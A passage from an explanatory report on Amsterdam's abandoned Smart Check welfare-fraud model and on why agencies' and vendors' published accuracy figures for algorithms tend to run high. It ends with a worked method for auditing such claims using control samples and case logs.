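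MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw investigated the project together and published their findings in June 2025. The fullest accounts are Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a reprint of the MIT Technology Review article, and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, which explains how the reporters tested the model.

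### The job Smart Check was meant to take over

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker reads the application and, if it looks suspicious, sends it to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon the applicant or visit their home unannounced. Caseworkers flagged about 7% of applicants. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, said that more than half of the investigations found nothing wrong. These figures suggest that investigators found a problem with at most 3.5% of applicants.

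Smart Check, which the city began designing in 2019, was meant to replace the caseworker's first reading. It scored each application on 15 items, including past benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file, and sent those scoring above 0.56 to the investigators. City staff still made every decision about benefits. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as stand-ins such as postal codes. They also chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that lets staff see how much each item contributed to a score.

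The city wanted to run fewer investigations and find errors in a larger share of them. Pulitzer Center's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), a summary of Trouw's story, reports that the aim was less to catch fraudsters than to keep people out of debt, since anyone who receives too much must pay it back. One city document projected that the model would spare up to 125 people a year from debt collection and save €2.4 million.

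That was ambitious. The pilot processed nearly 1,600 applications in about three months, or roughly 6,400 a year. If caseworkers flagged 7% of those and fewer than half of the flags were right, the old process found at most about 220 problems a year. To spare another 125 people, the city would have had to find over 50% more problems while investigating fewer applicants.

### Correcting the first version

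The developers trained Smart Check on 3,400 past investigations. City staff had labelled more than half of the applicants investigated "investigation-worthy", a judgement the city admitted was subjective. Someone had already found every one of these applicants suspicious. The model could therefore learn which suspicious applicants had made errors, but the data included no examples of the ordinary applicants who make up most of the caseload.

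For the first trial, the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. If neither the model nor the caseworkers had flagged an application, the city treated it as a correct pass, so it did not count errors that both missed.

This version was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. Lighthouse Reports obtained the results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants and calculated four fairness measures from them.

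| First version of Smart Check | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group that the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Share of the group that the model wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of people with no problem whom the model flagged (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse by three of these measures. By the second, it treated Dutch applicants worse, because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more often a mistake. The city chose the third measure because it saw needless investigations as the harm and thought every group should bear an equal share of them.

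To correct the model, the developers reweighted the past cases used in training. Among applicants with non-Western nationalities, they gave less weight to those who had been worth investigating and more weight to those who had not. They did the reverse for applicants with Western nationalities. This weakened the link between nationality and suspicion in the data, and the model then wrongly flagged about the same share of each group.

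The correction widened other gaps. Flags on non-Dutch applicants were already wrong less often than flags on Dutch applicants, and Lighthouse Reports found that this difference grew substantially after the correction. A model that flags fewer people in a group tends to drop the doubtful cases first, so its remaining flags on that group are more often right. The gap between full-time parents and other applicants also widened. The developers did not try to correct the bias against men, which remained.

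In internal tests, the corrected model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The city then entered it in the national Algorithm Register, where Dutch public bodies describe the algorithms they use. The entry, *Researchworthiness*, says that the model can judge which applications need investigation "better than a staff member" and treats groups more equally on almost all sensitive characteristics. These published claims rested on tests with old applications.

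### Three months of live use

The register entry dates the pilot to April to July 2023, which was the plan, but Lighthouse Reports says it ran from June to August. The model scored the new applications, and this time its flags could lead to real investigations.

The model flagged more people than the caseworkers had, although the city had built it to flag fewer people, and it was no better at finding the applications that deserved a closer look. Its bias had also reversed, and it was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others. It was also 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. The caseworkers had shown bias in the same directions.

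The comparison with caseworkers is weaker than it appears. Pulitzer Center's reprint says that a human reviewed the same applications alongside the model. Lighthouse Reports says that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two on the same applications. The register entry may explain the discrepancy, because it describes an investigator checking each flag before a full investigation began, which is a human review but not an independent screening. If that was the only human review, the city compared the model's results from the summer of 2023 with the caseworkers' results from an earlier period, and a change in who applied could account for part of the difference in results.

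It is also uncertain whether the model found more errors than caseworkers did. Lighthouse Reports writes that investigations increased while the "likelihood to find investigation worthy applications barely changed", which could mean that either the share of correct flags or the number of problems found stayed the same. Suppose caseworkers would have flagged 112 of the 1,600 applicants and been right about 50, and the model flagged twice as many. If the share of correct flags stayed the same, the model found about 100 problems and wrongly flagged about 124 people, compared with 62 for the caseworkers. If the number of problems found stayed at 50, it wrongly flagged 174 people. In both cases it failed the city's test of fewer investigations with better results, and only the first would suggest that it had any promise.

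Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold was too low, and the training data make this likely. The figures in the table imply that about half the people in that data deserved investigation. If the recall and false positive rate stayed the same in a caseload where only 7% did, the first version would flag about 27% of Dutch applicants, and only about one flag in nine would be right. This probably exaggerates the problem, because the innocent people in the training data had already looked suspicious to a caseworker, and ordinary applicants should score lower. Still, a threshold suited to a group where half the people deserve investigation will flag far too many ordinary applicants.

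The city could easily have raised the threshold, but the reversed bias is harder to explain. The correction balanced errors among past applicants, who may have differed from the new ones. The bias could also have been due to chance. If men and women applied in equal numbers, a gap of 22% would be clearly larger than chance only if the model wrongly flagged about 300 or more of the 1,600 applicants. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said that the city could not "definitely" say the model wasn't discriminating, but the pilot may also have had too few cases to show that it was.

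### The decision to stop

Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, told the city council in late November 2023 that he had decided to stop the pilot. (Another Lighthouse Reports page, *The Limits of Ethical AI*, says the city shelved the project in autumn 2024, but both detailed accounts give 2023.) A few months later he gave bias as the reason, rather than the model's failure to outperform caseworkers. He said he would have found it very difficult to justify a pilot that showed "enormous bias", and that other parties would have been right to criticize him.

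The city estimated that it spent about €500,000 on the model, plus €35,000 on a contract with the consulting firm Deloitte. The total is uncertain because several existing teams built the model alongside their other work, and council members never learned the exact cost. If the projected savings of €2.4 million a year had been right, the project would have paid for itself in under three months. A city that wanted to defend the model could have quoted that projection for years, as California has done with its $125 billion figure.

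### Why the bad result came out

The pilot was hard to present as a success partly because the city had written down its aims beforehand: fewer investigations, a larger share of them ending in rejection, no bias against vulnerable groups, and better results than caseworkers. Without the first aim, an official could have described the extra flags as more thorough checking. New York's gunshot contract, by contrast, gave the vendor a better score for sending more alerts.

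The city had also tested its caseworkers' decisions for bias in the same way as the model's, which agencies rarely do before they introduce such a system. But an agency can make this comparison without being candid about the results. The Department for Work and Pensions has a better-designed one and still publishes only a ratio.

Lighthouse Reports asked for the model's code and documents in early 2023, before the pilot began. The city, then confident that it had built a fair model, provided everything immediately. Elsewhere, Lighthouse had fought for more than a year to get such material. European data protection law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so the reporters wrote tests, officials ran them on the real data, and the city returned only totals, broken down by characteristics such as gender, citizenship and parenthood.

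This arrangement lets outsiders audit a system without seeing personal files, but they have to trust the city, which could have sent false numbers. Lighthouse Reports saw no sign of that, and the results largely matched the city's internal reports. Although the city cooperated, two years later it could not recreate its original split of cases into training and test data. The results for the corrected model led to the same conclusions as the city's published bias report, but the figures differed by more than rounding would explain.

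Amsterdam could also stop cheaply. It had built the model itself, so there was no vendor to compensate and no trade secret to protect.

Politics may have mattered as much as any of this. A national algorithm for childcare benefits helped produce false fraud accusations against nearly 35,000 parents, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Rotterdam suspended its own welfare model after an investigation by Lighthouse Reports. Because the same reporters already had Smart Check's code, Groot Wassink risked more by continuing than by admitting failure. One city is not enough to tell which of these conditions was decisive. But the British violence model's developers also disclosed a damaging error, and they too answered to outsiders, an ethics committee that published its papers.

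The city was not fully open about Smart Check. Council members learned of the pilot only in the month the city had planned to start it. The Algorithm Register entry now lists the model as out of use but still includes the claim that it judges applications better than staff. The entry was last changed in September 2025, nearly two years after the city abandoned the model. Incomplete entries are a wider problem in the register, according to Gemeente.nu's *Algoritmekader vaak papieren werkelijkheid, ingekochte algoritmes blinde vlek* (2026), a report on how Dutch municipalities handle algorithms.

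*Slimme Check* (2024), an item on the city's research site, openresearch.amsterdam, says that the Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, gave "valuable input". The council persuaded the city to drop age and other variables, but in March 2022 it also asked the city to stop the project.

### Another year, or never

De Koning and others on the team wanted about 12 more months to refine the model. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that stopping meant going back to caseworkers whom the city's own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. Jiahao Chen, an ethical AI consultant, asked why people hold software to a higher standard than staff, whose bias nobody had tried to correct systematically.

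The critics objected to the project itself. The Participation Council argued that screening everyone with an algorithm was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, wrote that balancing errors between nationalities would not guarantee fairness to groups such as migrant women, or migrant women in certain postal codes. He also doubted that a government may judge people by the past behaviour of others. He suggested an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied.

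The council's 3% figure counts against any broad screening, including by caseworkers, who face the same base rate. De Zwart's point about smaller groups also applies to staff, as Berkers says, but it weakens the case for another year of trials. If 1,600 applications were barely enough to detect a 22% gap between men and women, a year's worth would still be too few to test many smaller groups. De Zwart's objection to judging people by others' records does not depend on accuracy, so no pilot could answer it. Amnesty International wants a ban on governments' use of risk-profiling algorithms and wants agencies to stop using them now (van Trigt, 2026).

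The officials had a reasonable case on effectiveness for one more test with a higher threshold. The test would have required caseworkers to screen the same applications without seeing the model's scores, and investigators to check a random sample of the applications that neither the caseworkers nor the model had flagged. Without both steps, the city would still have been arguing over the same comparison after another 12 months.

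Bodaar now rules out using AI to evaluate welfare applicants. The city promised a report on bias in its caseworkers' decisions, but by June 2025 it had postponed publication several times.

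## Why the published figures run high

Within months of first using their model on new applications, Amsterdam's own staff found that it did worse than the city had claimed. Outsiders made the discovery in most of the other cases, and they checked nine of the twelve published figures in the table.

| System | Published figure | What raised it | Who checked, and the result | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
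| Facial recognition, London | 0.1% error rate (Metropolitan Police) | Denominator: everyone who walked past | Academic observers, 2019: 19% of matches verified | The rate became the national measure; the system later improved |
| Crime forecasts, PredPol | 7.4% less crime (founders) | Baseline: an estimate of crime with no patrols | The Markup, 2023: under 0.5% of forecasts right in one city | Company due to close that year |
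| Violence model, West Midlands | 54% and 74% precision (project team) | Training data: a coding error | The developers, 2020: real precision "significantly lower" | Paused by late 2021 |
| Gunshot alerts, ShotSpotter | 97% accuracy (company) | Ground truth: an alert is right unless a client complains | New York City Comptroller, 2024: 8–20% of alerts confirmed | New York renewed the contract |
| Housing benefit reviews | Two in three flagged claims wrong (DWP) | Test data: a pilot that live use did not match | Big Brother Watch, 2024: one in three | Cause of the drop unknown |
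| Universal Credit advances | Three times better than random selection (DWP) | The two rates behind the ratio unpublished | National Audit Office and MPs, 2025: savings under £5 million, cost unknown | DWP still quotes the ratio |
| Unemployment fraud, Michigan | Penalty fund up from $3 million to $69 million | Ground truth: silence counted as fraud | The agency, after lawsuits: 93% of automatic findings wrong | $20 million settlement |
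| Unemployment fraud, California | $125 billion of fraud stopped (state) | Method unpublished | State Auditor, 2023: the agency could not measure its effect | Still on the agency's website in 2026 |
| Phone tracking, Israel | Nearly 30% of patients found (officials) | Denominator: patients, not people quarantined | State Comptroller, 2020: 3.5% of contacts tested positive | Phased out, then a move to resume it in 2021 |
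| Cough test, ResApp | 92% of infections detected (company) | Test data: an exploratory trial | Independent study, 2022: 84%, with twice the false positive rate | Pfizer still bought the company |
| Sepsis warnings, Epic | AUC of 0.76–0.83 (company) | Details not public | Hospital researchers, pooled in 2026: 0.65 | Epic advises hospitals to adapt the newer version |
| Welfare screening, Amsterdam | Better than staff at choosing cases (city) | Test data: old applications | The city, 2023: no better | The city dropped it |

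Only the violence model's figure was plainly false, since the corrected program gave a different result. Most of the others were true or impossible to test. The Metropolitan Police did have about one false alert per thousand faces, and Michigan's fund did hold $69 million. An explanation of inflation therefore has to cover more than lying, including why organizations publish the most flattering of several true numbers and why they rarely collect the ones that would contradict it.

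### Buyers who cannot test the product

A high figure helps a vendor sell its product, and customers usually can't tell whether the figure is right. The economist George Akerlof analysed this kind of market in 1970, using used cars as his example. Suppose half the fraud-detection products on sale are worth £1 million to an agency and the other half £200,000. An agency that can't tell them apart will pay no more than the average, £600,000. If a good product costs £700,000 to build and test, its vendor drops out, and the agency is left with the poor ones.

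A published accuracy rate doesn't reliably distinguish good products from bad ones, because a bad vendor can print 97% as easily as a good one. A test that the buyer controls is more informative, because a weak product is likely to fail it. Pfizer made its price for ResApp depend on such a test. Police forces buying ShotSpotter have mostly relied on the company's audits, although *The need for rigorous software verification and validation of ShotSpotter* (Matthews, Murray and Dean, 2022), a paper by three software specialists, called for independent engineering tests of the kind that other critical software undergoes.

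Recent research on "AI washing", the practice of overstating a company's use of AI, suggests that companies' promotion of AI is a poor guide to their investment in it. Wen and Guo (2026), in *Talk, Walk, and Market Response*, studied non-financial companies listed in mainland China from 2018 to mid-2025. They scored how heavily each company promoted AI in its reports and investor slides, then measured its investment through patents, AI assets on the balance sheet and the pay of key technical staff. Promotion did not predict later investment, and the gap between the two was wider among companies that were short of finance. They also cite a 2025 study by Li, which found that American companies' talk about AI barely predicted their later hiring of AI staff.

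These studies measure whether companies invest in AI, not whether their products work, and a company can buy a good model instead of building one. Wen and Guo also used an AI model to judge how exaggerated the slides were, so their measure has its own error rate. But the results fit Akerlof's argument: if investors could easily verify AI claims, empty ones would not be worth making.

Medicine has better evidence on what happens when the seller pays for the test. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review by Cochrane, an international network that assesses medical evidence, combined 75 papers comparing industry-sponsored studies of drugs and devices with other studies. The sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable conclusion. Their conclusions also matched their results less often.

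The usual checks on a study's method did not explain the difference. Sponsored studies did as well as the others on most checks and better on blinding, which means hiding from patients or doctors who gets which treatment. A company can run a careful study and still tilt the result, for example by comparing its product with a weak treatment. PredPol's founders did something similar, perhaps unintentionally, when they ran a properly randomized trial but took their headline figure from a comparison with no patrols.

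*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* (Siena, Papamanolis et al., 2023) examined 600 influential trials. Of those funded only by industry, 92% reached conclusions favouring the sponsor's product, against 80% of those with mixed funding. Some of the gap may be innocent, because companies tend to pay for large trials of products that already look promising. Outsiders can seldom check whether it is, because only one of the 303 trials funded solely by industry had made its data available.

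Patel and colleagues' review of Epic's hospital models is the closest equivalent for deployed AI, and the company's figures were also higher than the independent ones there. Part of the gap could be because the figures came from different patients.

ShotSpotter's audits show how a vendor can pay for a check and learn very little from it. Edgeworth Economics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy, 2019-2022* (2023) put accuracy for 2022 at 97.63%, almost exactly the figure for the previous three years, using the same records of clients' complaints. The vendor's web page *Has ShotSpotter or any of its customers ever tested the system for false alerts?* gives a false positive rate of 0.5%, which is also based on those complaints. The digital rights group EFF, relying on court testimony reported by VICE, wrote that the company's accuracy claims came from its marketing department. ShotSpotter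 (2021) called this a distortion and said the 97% came directly from police reports. That may well be right, since the complaints behind the figure come from the police.

### What agencies gain from a high figure

A public agency should be a sceptical customer, and sometimes it is before it buys a system. Once it has bought one, a poor result reflects on the officials who signed the contract. The agency may also need the figure to defend its budget or an intrusion on privacy. Israel's Health Ministry produced its estimate of 304 lives saved while the country's auditor and critics were questioning whether a security service should track patients' phones at all. California began quoting increasingly large figures for prevented fraud after criminals had taken billions from its unemployment program and the public wanted to see the state act.

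Planners call deliberate distortion of this kind strategic misrepresentation. According to *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022), it should be strongest where political and organizational pressure is high. The best-known evidence comes from transport. In *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2002) compared the estimated and actual costs of 258 projects worth $90 billion. Costs exceeded the estimate in 86% of the projects, and the average overrun across all 258 was 28%. They argued that honest mistakes should produce overestimates as well as underestimates, and concluded that lying was the best explanation.

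Flyvbjerg and colleagues found the largest errors in rail projects, where costs ran 45% over estimates, and the smallest in roads, at 20%. They suggested that low estimates help rail lines, bridges and tunnels, which often have to win a vote, more than highways, because American states receive most highway money by formula. Rail lines and tunnels are also harder to build, which could produce the same pattern. The researchers wrote that they had not conclusively proved that lying was the main cause, and that doing so would require asking many forecasters about their intentions.

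Success figures are claims about benefits, so evidence about costs provides only half of the comparison. *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy* (Flyvbjerg and Bester, 2021) examined both the costs and the benefits of 2,062 public investments in 104 countries. On average, rail lines cost 40% more than planned and carried 34% fewer passengers, so the benefit-cost ratio used to justify a typical line was roughly twice the actual ratio. Across all types of project, however, benefits fell only 6% short, and benefit forecasts for roads, bridges, buildings and power plants were fairly accurate.

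That is a reason not to claim that public bodies always exaggerate what their projects achieve. But the cars on a new road are much easier to count than the frauds a system prevented or the gunshots it missed, and forecasters who don't expect anyone to check their figures have less reason to be careful.

### Paying for the number

New York's contract with ShotSpotter gave the company a better score for every extra alert, whether or not the alert was correct. English hospitals and ambulance services provide the fullest record of what happens when an organization's rewards depend on a number it reports itself.

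In the early 2000s, the government published a star rating for each health service organization in England, based on about 50 kinds of target, and managers who did badly risked losing their jobs. One target, in place since 1996, was for ambulances to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) reports that some services managed only 40% in 1999–2000, but after the target began to count towards the ratings, even the worst reached nearly 70%.

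The health inspectorate then looked at the distribution of reported times. Normally, the number of calls should fall gradually as the time gets longer, with no jump at eight minutes. But a third of ambulance services had "corrected" their records, and some showed a spike at eight minutes with too few calls just after it. Staff had apparently recorded calls that took between eight and nine minutes as taking eight minutes or less.

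Other organizations changed the definitions rather than the records, as Michigan did by counting a failure to reply as fraud. Hospitals had to admit emergency patients to a bed within 12 hours, and some met the target by counting trolleys in hallways as beds. Ambulance services classed anywhere from under 10% to over 50% of calls as life-threatening, which made their results hard to compare.

Gaming also harmed people whose treatment the targets did not cover. One hospital met its target for new eye patients by delaying follow-up appointments, and 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result.

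Official waiting times in emergency departments also differed from what patients remembered. In 2004–05, hospitals reported dealing with 96% of patients within four hours, but only 77% of patients surveyed said they had been dealt with in that time. Memory is unreliable, but probably not enough to explain a 19-point gap in one direction.

By March 2003 almost nobody in England was officially waiting more than a year for planned hospital treatment, compared with 10% of those on the list in Scotland and 22% in Northern Ireland, neither of which had star ratings. Bevan and Hood thought that much of England's improvement could be real, but that nobody could say how much because the government had not systematically audited the data. They called this gap an "audit hole" and raised the possibility that ministers preferred not to look.

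Bevan and Hood also allow for honest organizations. They describe a London hospital that twice drew attention to its own poor results in heart and lung transplants and suspended the operations before anyone made it do so. Amsterdam and the developers of the British violence model behaved in much the same way. Bevan and Hood worry that such organizations learn that honesty puts them at a disadvantage when their neighbours are gaming the same target.

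### Inflation without any intent to deceive

Much of the inflation in the table can happen without a bad motive. Organizations rarely check the cases their system did not flag, for instance, because their budget for checks finds more when spent on flagged cases. The fraud model in the first section has a base rate of 1% and a precision of 15%, so checking 1,000 flagged claims finds about 150 frauds, while checking 1,000 random claims finds about ten. At £22 a check, the cost that Big Brother Watch's figures imply for housing benefit reviews, the random sample costs only £22,000. But a manager whose target is frauds found will see it as missing 140 frauds, and ten cases are too few to estimate recall precisely anyway.

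The missing data then limits later evaluations. *Wilson Center Releases Independent Evaluation of Fayetteville's ShotSpotter Installation*, which describes a Duke University study in North Carolina, reports that the available data had no comparable outcomes for shootings that only 911 callers had reported. The researchers therefore could not say whether alerts were more accurate than calls, which a city needs to know when deciding whether to pay for the system.

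Reviewers can also inflate a figure by trusting the software's flags. Suppose software flags benefit claims at random, and caseworkers find 10% of claims clearly wrong and another 20% doubtful. If they know which claims were flagged, they may refuse the doubtful claims that were flagged and approve the other doubtful ones. They will then refuse 30% of flagged claims and 10% of the rest. The agency can announce that its software is three times better at finding bad claims than the ordinary process, even though the flags were random.

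DWP hid the scores from caseworkers when it tested its advances model, so the scores couldn't influence their decisions. This is the best reason to believe its reported ratio of three. Most of the other organizations had no such safeguard. Officers in the London facial recognition trials mostly stopped the wrong people. They may have deferred to the system, or the photographs may have been hard to compare.

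The third innocent cause is the way organizations choose which pilots to expand. Suppose an agency tries a system at ten sites, with 50 flagged cases at each, and that the true hit rate is 30% everywhere. Chance alone makes the results differ. The standard deviation of the hit rate at one site, which measures its typical distance from 30%, is

√(0.3 × 0.7 / 50) ≈ 6.5 percentage points

Suppose ten sites test a system whose true rate is 30%, and their results have a standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points. The best result will be on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the true rate, or roughly 40% (30 + 1.5 × 6.5), and the worst will be about 20%. In six out of ten such trials, at least one site will reach 40%.

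If the agency expands the system based on the best site's result, the rate in live use will be 30%, and the drop will look like a problem with the rollout, even though nobody lied and the 40% was counted correctly. The same thing happens when ten vendors each run one pilot and only the most successful issues a press release. Larger pilots shrink the effect. With 200 cases per site, the best site's rate is about 35%, and with 500 it is about 33%.

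Flyvbjerg and Bester acknowledge the same problem in their own data. If governments build only the projects that look good on paper, those projects will disappoint on average, even when every estimate was honest. Flyvbjerg (2013), in *Survival of the Unfittest*, makes the harsher argument that the projects promoters have made to look best win approval and then perform worst. Selection weakens the 2002 argument that forecasters lied, because honest estimates will also err on one side once governments have rejected the projects that look unpromising.

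Luck can explain a fall of ten points, but hardly the one in DWP's housing benefit reviews, where the hit rate halved from two in three to one in three. If the true rate was always one in three, a site with 50 cases would almost never show two in three, a result about five standard deviations too high. A site with ten cases would show seven or more hits about one time in 50. Unless that pilot was tiny, the cases or the reviewers must have differed. ResApp's false positive rate also rose too far for chance to be the main reason, from 20% among nearly 300 uninfected patients to 42%.

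### Why inflated figures survive

Some figures can't be checked because the evidence is kept secret. DWP withheld much of the public record of its advances model, and ID.me holds the identity data that California would need to evaluate it. The Markup could test PredPol's forecasts only because the company had left them on an unprotected server, linked from a page on the Los Angeles police website. Access to the data was later restricted.

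Publication in a journal is a weaker check on a product's performance than it sounds. The criminologist David Weisburd told The Markup that he had reviewed a 2011 paper by two of PredPol's founders and approved its ideas about modelling crime. Such a reviewer judges a method and cannot know how a product based on it will perform in a small New Jersey city seven years later.

Checks also tend to come too late to change a purchase. The NYPD signed its first ShotSpotter contract in 2014 and had paid the company $45.4 million by June 2023, a year before the New York City Comptroller published the share of alerts that police had confirmed. PredPol was already closing when The Markup published its results. Israel's audit came sooner, seven months after the phone tracking began, and reached the government while the program was still running.

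Organizations seldom lose much when they are caught inflating figures, leaving aside the legal penalties that a later section covers. Michigan paid $20 million, but only after years of litigation by the people it had accused. New York renewed SoundThinking's contract within eight months of the audit. In Portland, Oregon, according to OPB (2022), a company representative was following comments about ShotSpotter on Twitter every day and had prepared seven pages of talking points to answer critics. Answering critics this way costs a vendor far less than running live-fire tests.

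Financial markets seem to correct exaggeration faster than cities do. In Wen and Guo's data, the share prices of companies that talked up AI rose abnormally for three to six months after disclosure, then fell over the next six. Long-term investors such as social security funds noticed the exaggeration partly by visiting the companies, and when they sold, other investors did too. A city cannot leave a three-year contract as easily as an investor can sell shares, and its residents cannot choose another police force.

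### What exposed cases cannot show

All of these cases are known because somebody exposed them, so they show much about how figures become inflated but not how often. Auditors choose systems that have drawn complaints, and reporters drop stories in which the figure turns out to be sound. This account covers only a handful of the roughly 100 police AI tools that the College of Policing is examining, and the table would look the same if all the others had accurate figures.

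Research on AI washing has not established how common it is. *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy* (2026), a review of the field, notes that there are no consistent criteria for deciding whether a company is doing it, or how much. *Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning* (2026) analyzes 88,412 quarterly records from 4,892 Chinese companies. It splits each company's disclosures into separate claims and looks for images or video that support them. But it validates its labels against the securities regulator's enforcement records, which cover only the companies that the regulator caught.

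Two sources come closer to an unselected sample. Bevan and Hood cite spot checks at 41 English hospital organizations in 2002, which found reporting errors at 19 and evidence of deliberate misreporting at three. If AI figures are similar, mistakes are common and deceit is much rarer, though the checks covered waiting times, not software. The review of Epic's models collected the published independent tests whatever their result, and found one figure that held up, one slightly high and three clearly too high. Researchers may be more inclined to test a model they already distrust, so even this review probably overstates the problem.

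Critics have motives too, and their figures go wrong in the same ways. Newspapers took a finding that 81% of facial recognition matches were unverified and reported it as a claim about innocent people. A University of Michigan brief (2026) argues that ShotSpotter burdens police with "false positive" reports, citing a 2021 finding that 89% of alerts in Chicago led police to no gun-related crime. But as in New York, alerts that police could not confirm are not necessarily false.

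SoundThinking's chief executive sent New York's Comptroller a letter with recordings of alerts that police had never confirmed, and said that even an untrained listener could tell they were gunfire (SoundThinking, 2024).

However, the company chose the recordings itself, and listeners who hear them are only repeating a judgement that its reviewers had already made by ear. The recordings show that some unconfirmed alerts were probably real shootings. To learn how many, someone would have to pick recordings at random and compare them with evidence other than the sound.

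## How to audit a published success figure

The core of an audit is comparing randomly chosen cases with independent evidence, but an auditor usually starts with one sentence in a press release. Suppose a benefit agency that handles 200,000 claims a year announces that its fraud software "catches 90% of fraud and saved £10 million last year". The agency is invented, but its mistakes are modelled on the real cases. An auditor can test the announcement in seven steps, the first two of which need little or no help from the agency.

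### 1. Restate the claim as a fraction

The auditor writes down the figure's numerator and denominator, their unit, the period they cover, and where each number came from. Here the press office explains that the 90% is 2,000 divided by 2,222. The 2,000 are claims that the software flagged and investigators confirmed as fraud. The 2,222 are all the frauds the agency knows about, including 222 found through tip-offs, so frauds that nobody noticed are in neither number.

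The auditor needs to know whether the figure counts people or claims, and what period it covers. One person may make several claims, and because investigations take months, a figure published soon after the year ends leaves out those still open. The £10 million is 2,000 frauds multiplied by £5,000, the average value of a claim. If the agency can't supply the numerator and denominator, the auditor can stop here and report that the figure is unsupported.

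### 2. Check it against public totals

If 2,000 frauds are 90% of the total, only 1.1% of claims are fraudulent. Suppose the agency's own annual statistics put fraud at 1.5% to 3% of claims, or 3,000 to 6,000 a year. The software would then have caught between a third and two-thirds of it. This does not yet disprove the 90%, because the statistics may use a wider definition of fraud, but the auditor can now ask whether the two definitions match.

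One identity is useful for checks of this kind:

recall = lift × share of cases flagged

Recall equals lift multiplied by the share of cases flagged. If a vendor advertises software with a lift of 20, meaning 20 times better than chance, and says elsewhere that it flags 1% of claims, those figures imply a recall of 20%. Because recall can't exceed 100%, software that flags 5% of cases can't have a lift above 20.

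Dividing California's $125 billion by the number of people blocked gives an implied loss of about $47,400 per person, which was enough to cast doubt on the figure. But passing these checks proves little, because a made-up number can be plausible.

### 3. Obtain the case-level log

The log should have one row for every case, including those the software did not flag. Each row needs the date, the score, the threshold in force, the software version, the reviewer's decision and any later reversal. The auditor first recounts the published totals from the log, then traces a few dozen rows back to the original files. At this stage the auditor should also find out what "upheld" means, because in Michigan and California it could mean that the claimant had not answered a message.

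Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, add complaint records, records of how staff oversee the software, and interviews with those staff. They also want auditors to write down the question, the software version and the methods before testing begins, and to record and explain any later change. Without such a plan, an auditor who tries 20 ways of slicing the data can find one that makes the agency look good or bad.

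Many agencies do not hold the data themselves. Kalkar and colleagues describe how Michigan's unemployment agency, which relied on the company FAST Enterprises to answer data requests, failed to give the state's Auditor General complete and timely records. They recommend treating "insufficient evidence" as a legitimate audit finding, so that nobody gains by withholding records.

Some organizations offer a substitute for the full log. In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) tested how far auditors can trust the usual substitutes. They built one model to predict reoffending among people on parole in Georgia and another to predict public health insurance coverage in New York. They measured the racial gaps in each model's output, then repeated the audit with degraded data.

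| What the auditor receives | Result |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 1,000 cases | Unreliable, and sometimes wrong about which group the model disadvantages |
| Data with an important variable missing | Tends to understate large gaps |
| Totals with random noise added to protect individuals | Reliable, unless the sample is small and the noise heavy |
| Synthetic data, which software generates to resemble the real records | Understated the gaps throughout |

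In the reoffending model, the true gap between Black and white people was seven percentage points. The gap ran in the wrong direction in more than one in ten samples of 1,000 cases and in a quarter of samples of 500. Zaccour and colleagues studied gaps between groups, which take more data to measure than a single precision figure does. Their warning about synthetic data probably applies to success figures too, since an auditor cannot count real frauds in invented records.

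### 4. Check a control sample, blind

The 90% in the example comes from the selective labels problem, in which an organization learns the truth only about cases that an earlier decision singled out. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) credits Lakkaraju and colleagues with formalizing the problem for machine learning in 2017. Medical statisticians had described a closely related problem, verification bias, by 1983. If doctors send only the patients they suspect are ill for the definitive test, they never learn how many of the others were ill.

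When staff overrule the software, whether the outcome shows who was right can depend on which way they overruled it. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) explains this with an example from lending. If loan officers approved an applicant whom the software would have refused, the repayment record shows who was right, but if they refused an applicant whom the software would have approved, there was no loan and so no record.

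A larger sample does not help if it is selected in the same way. A hospital can test its model on a million patients, but if doctors ordered a laboratory test for all of them, the result may not hold for other patients. *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022) adds that once staff act on a model, the model also changes which outcomes they record.

The remedy is to investigate a random sample of unflagged cases. In the example, the software flagged 10,000 claims and did not flag the other 190,000. Investigators check a random 2,000 of those 190,000 and find 20 frauds, a rate of 1%.

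| Measure | Calculation | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 2,000 / 10,000 | 20% | counted in full |
| Missed frauds | 1% of 190,000 | 1,900 | 1,160 to 2,930 |
| Recall | 2,000 / (2,000 + 1,900) | 51% | 41% to 63% |
| Base rate | 3,900 / 200,000 | about 2% | 1.6% to 2.5% |
| Lift | 20% / 1.95% | about 10 | 8 to 13 |

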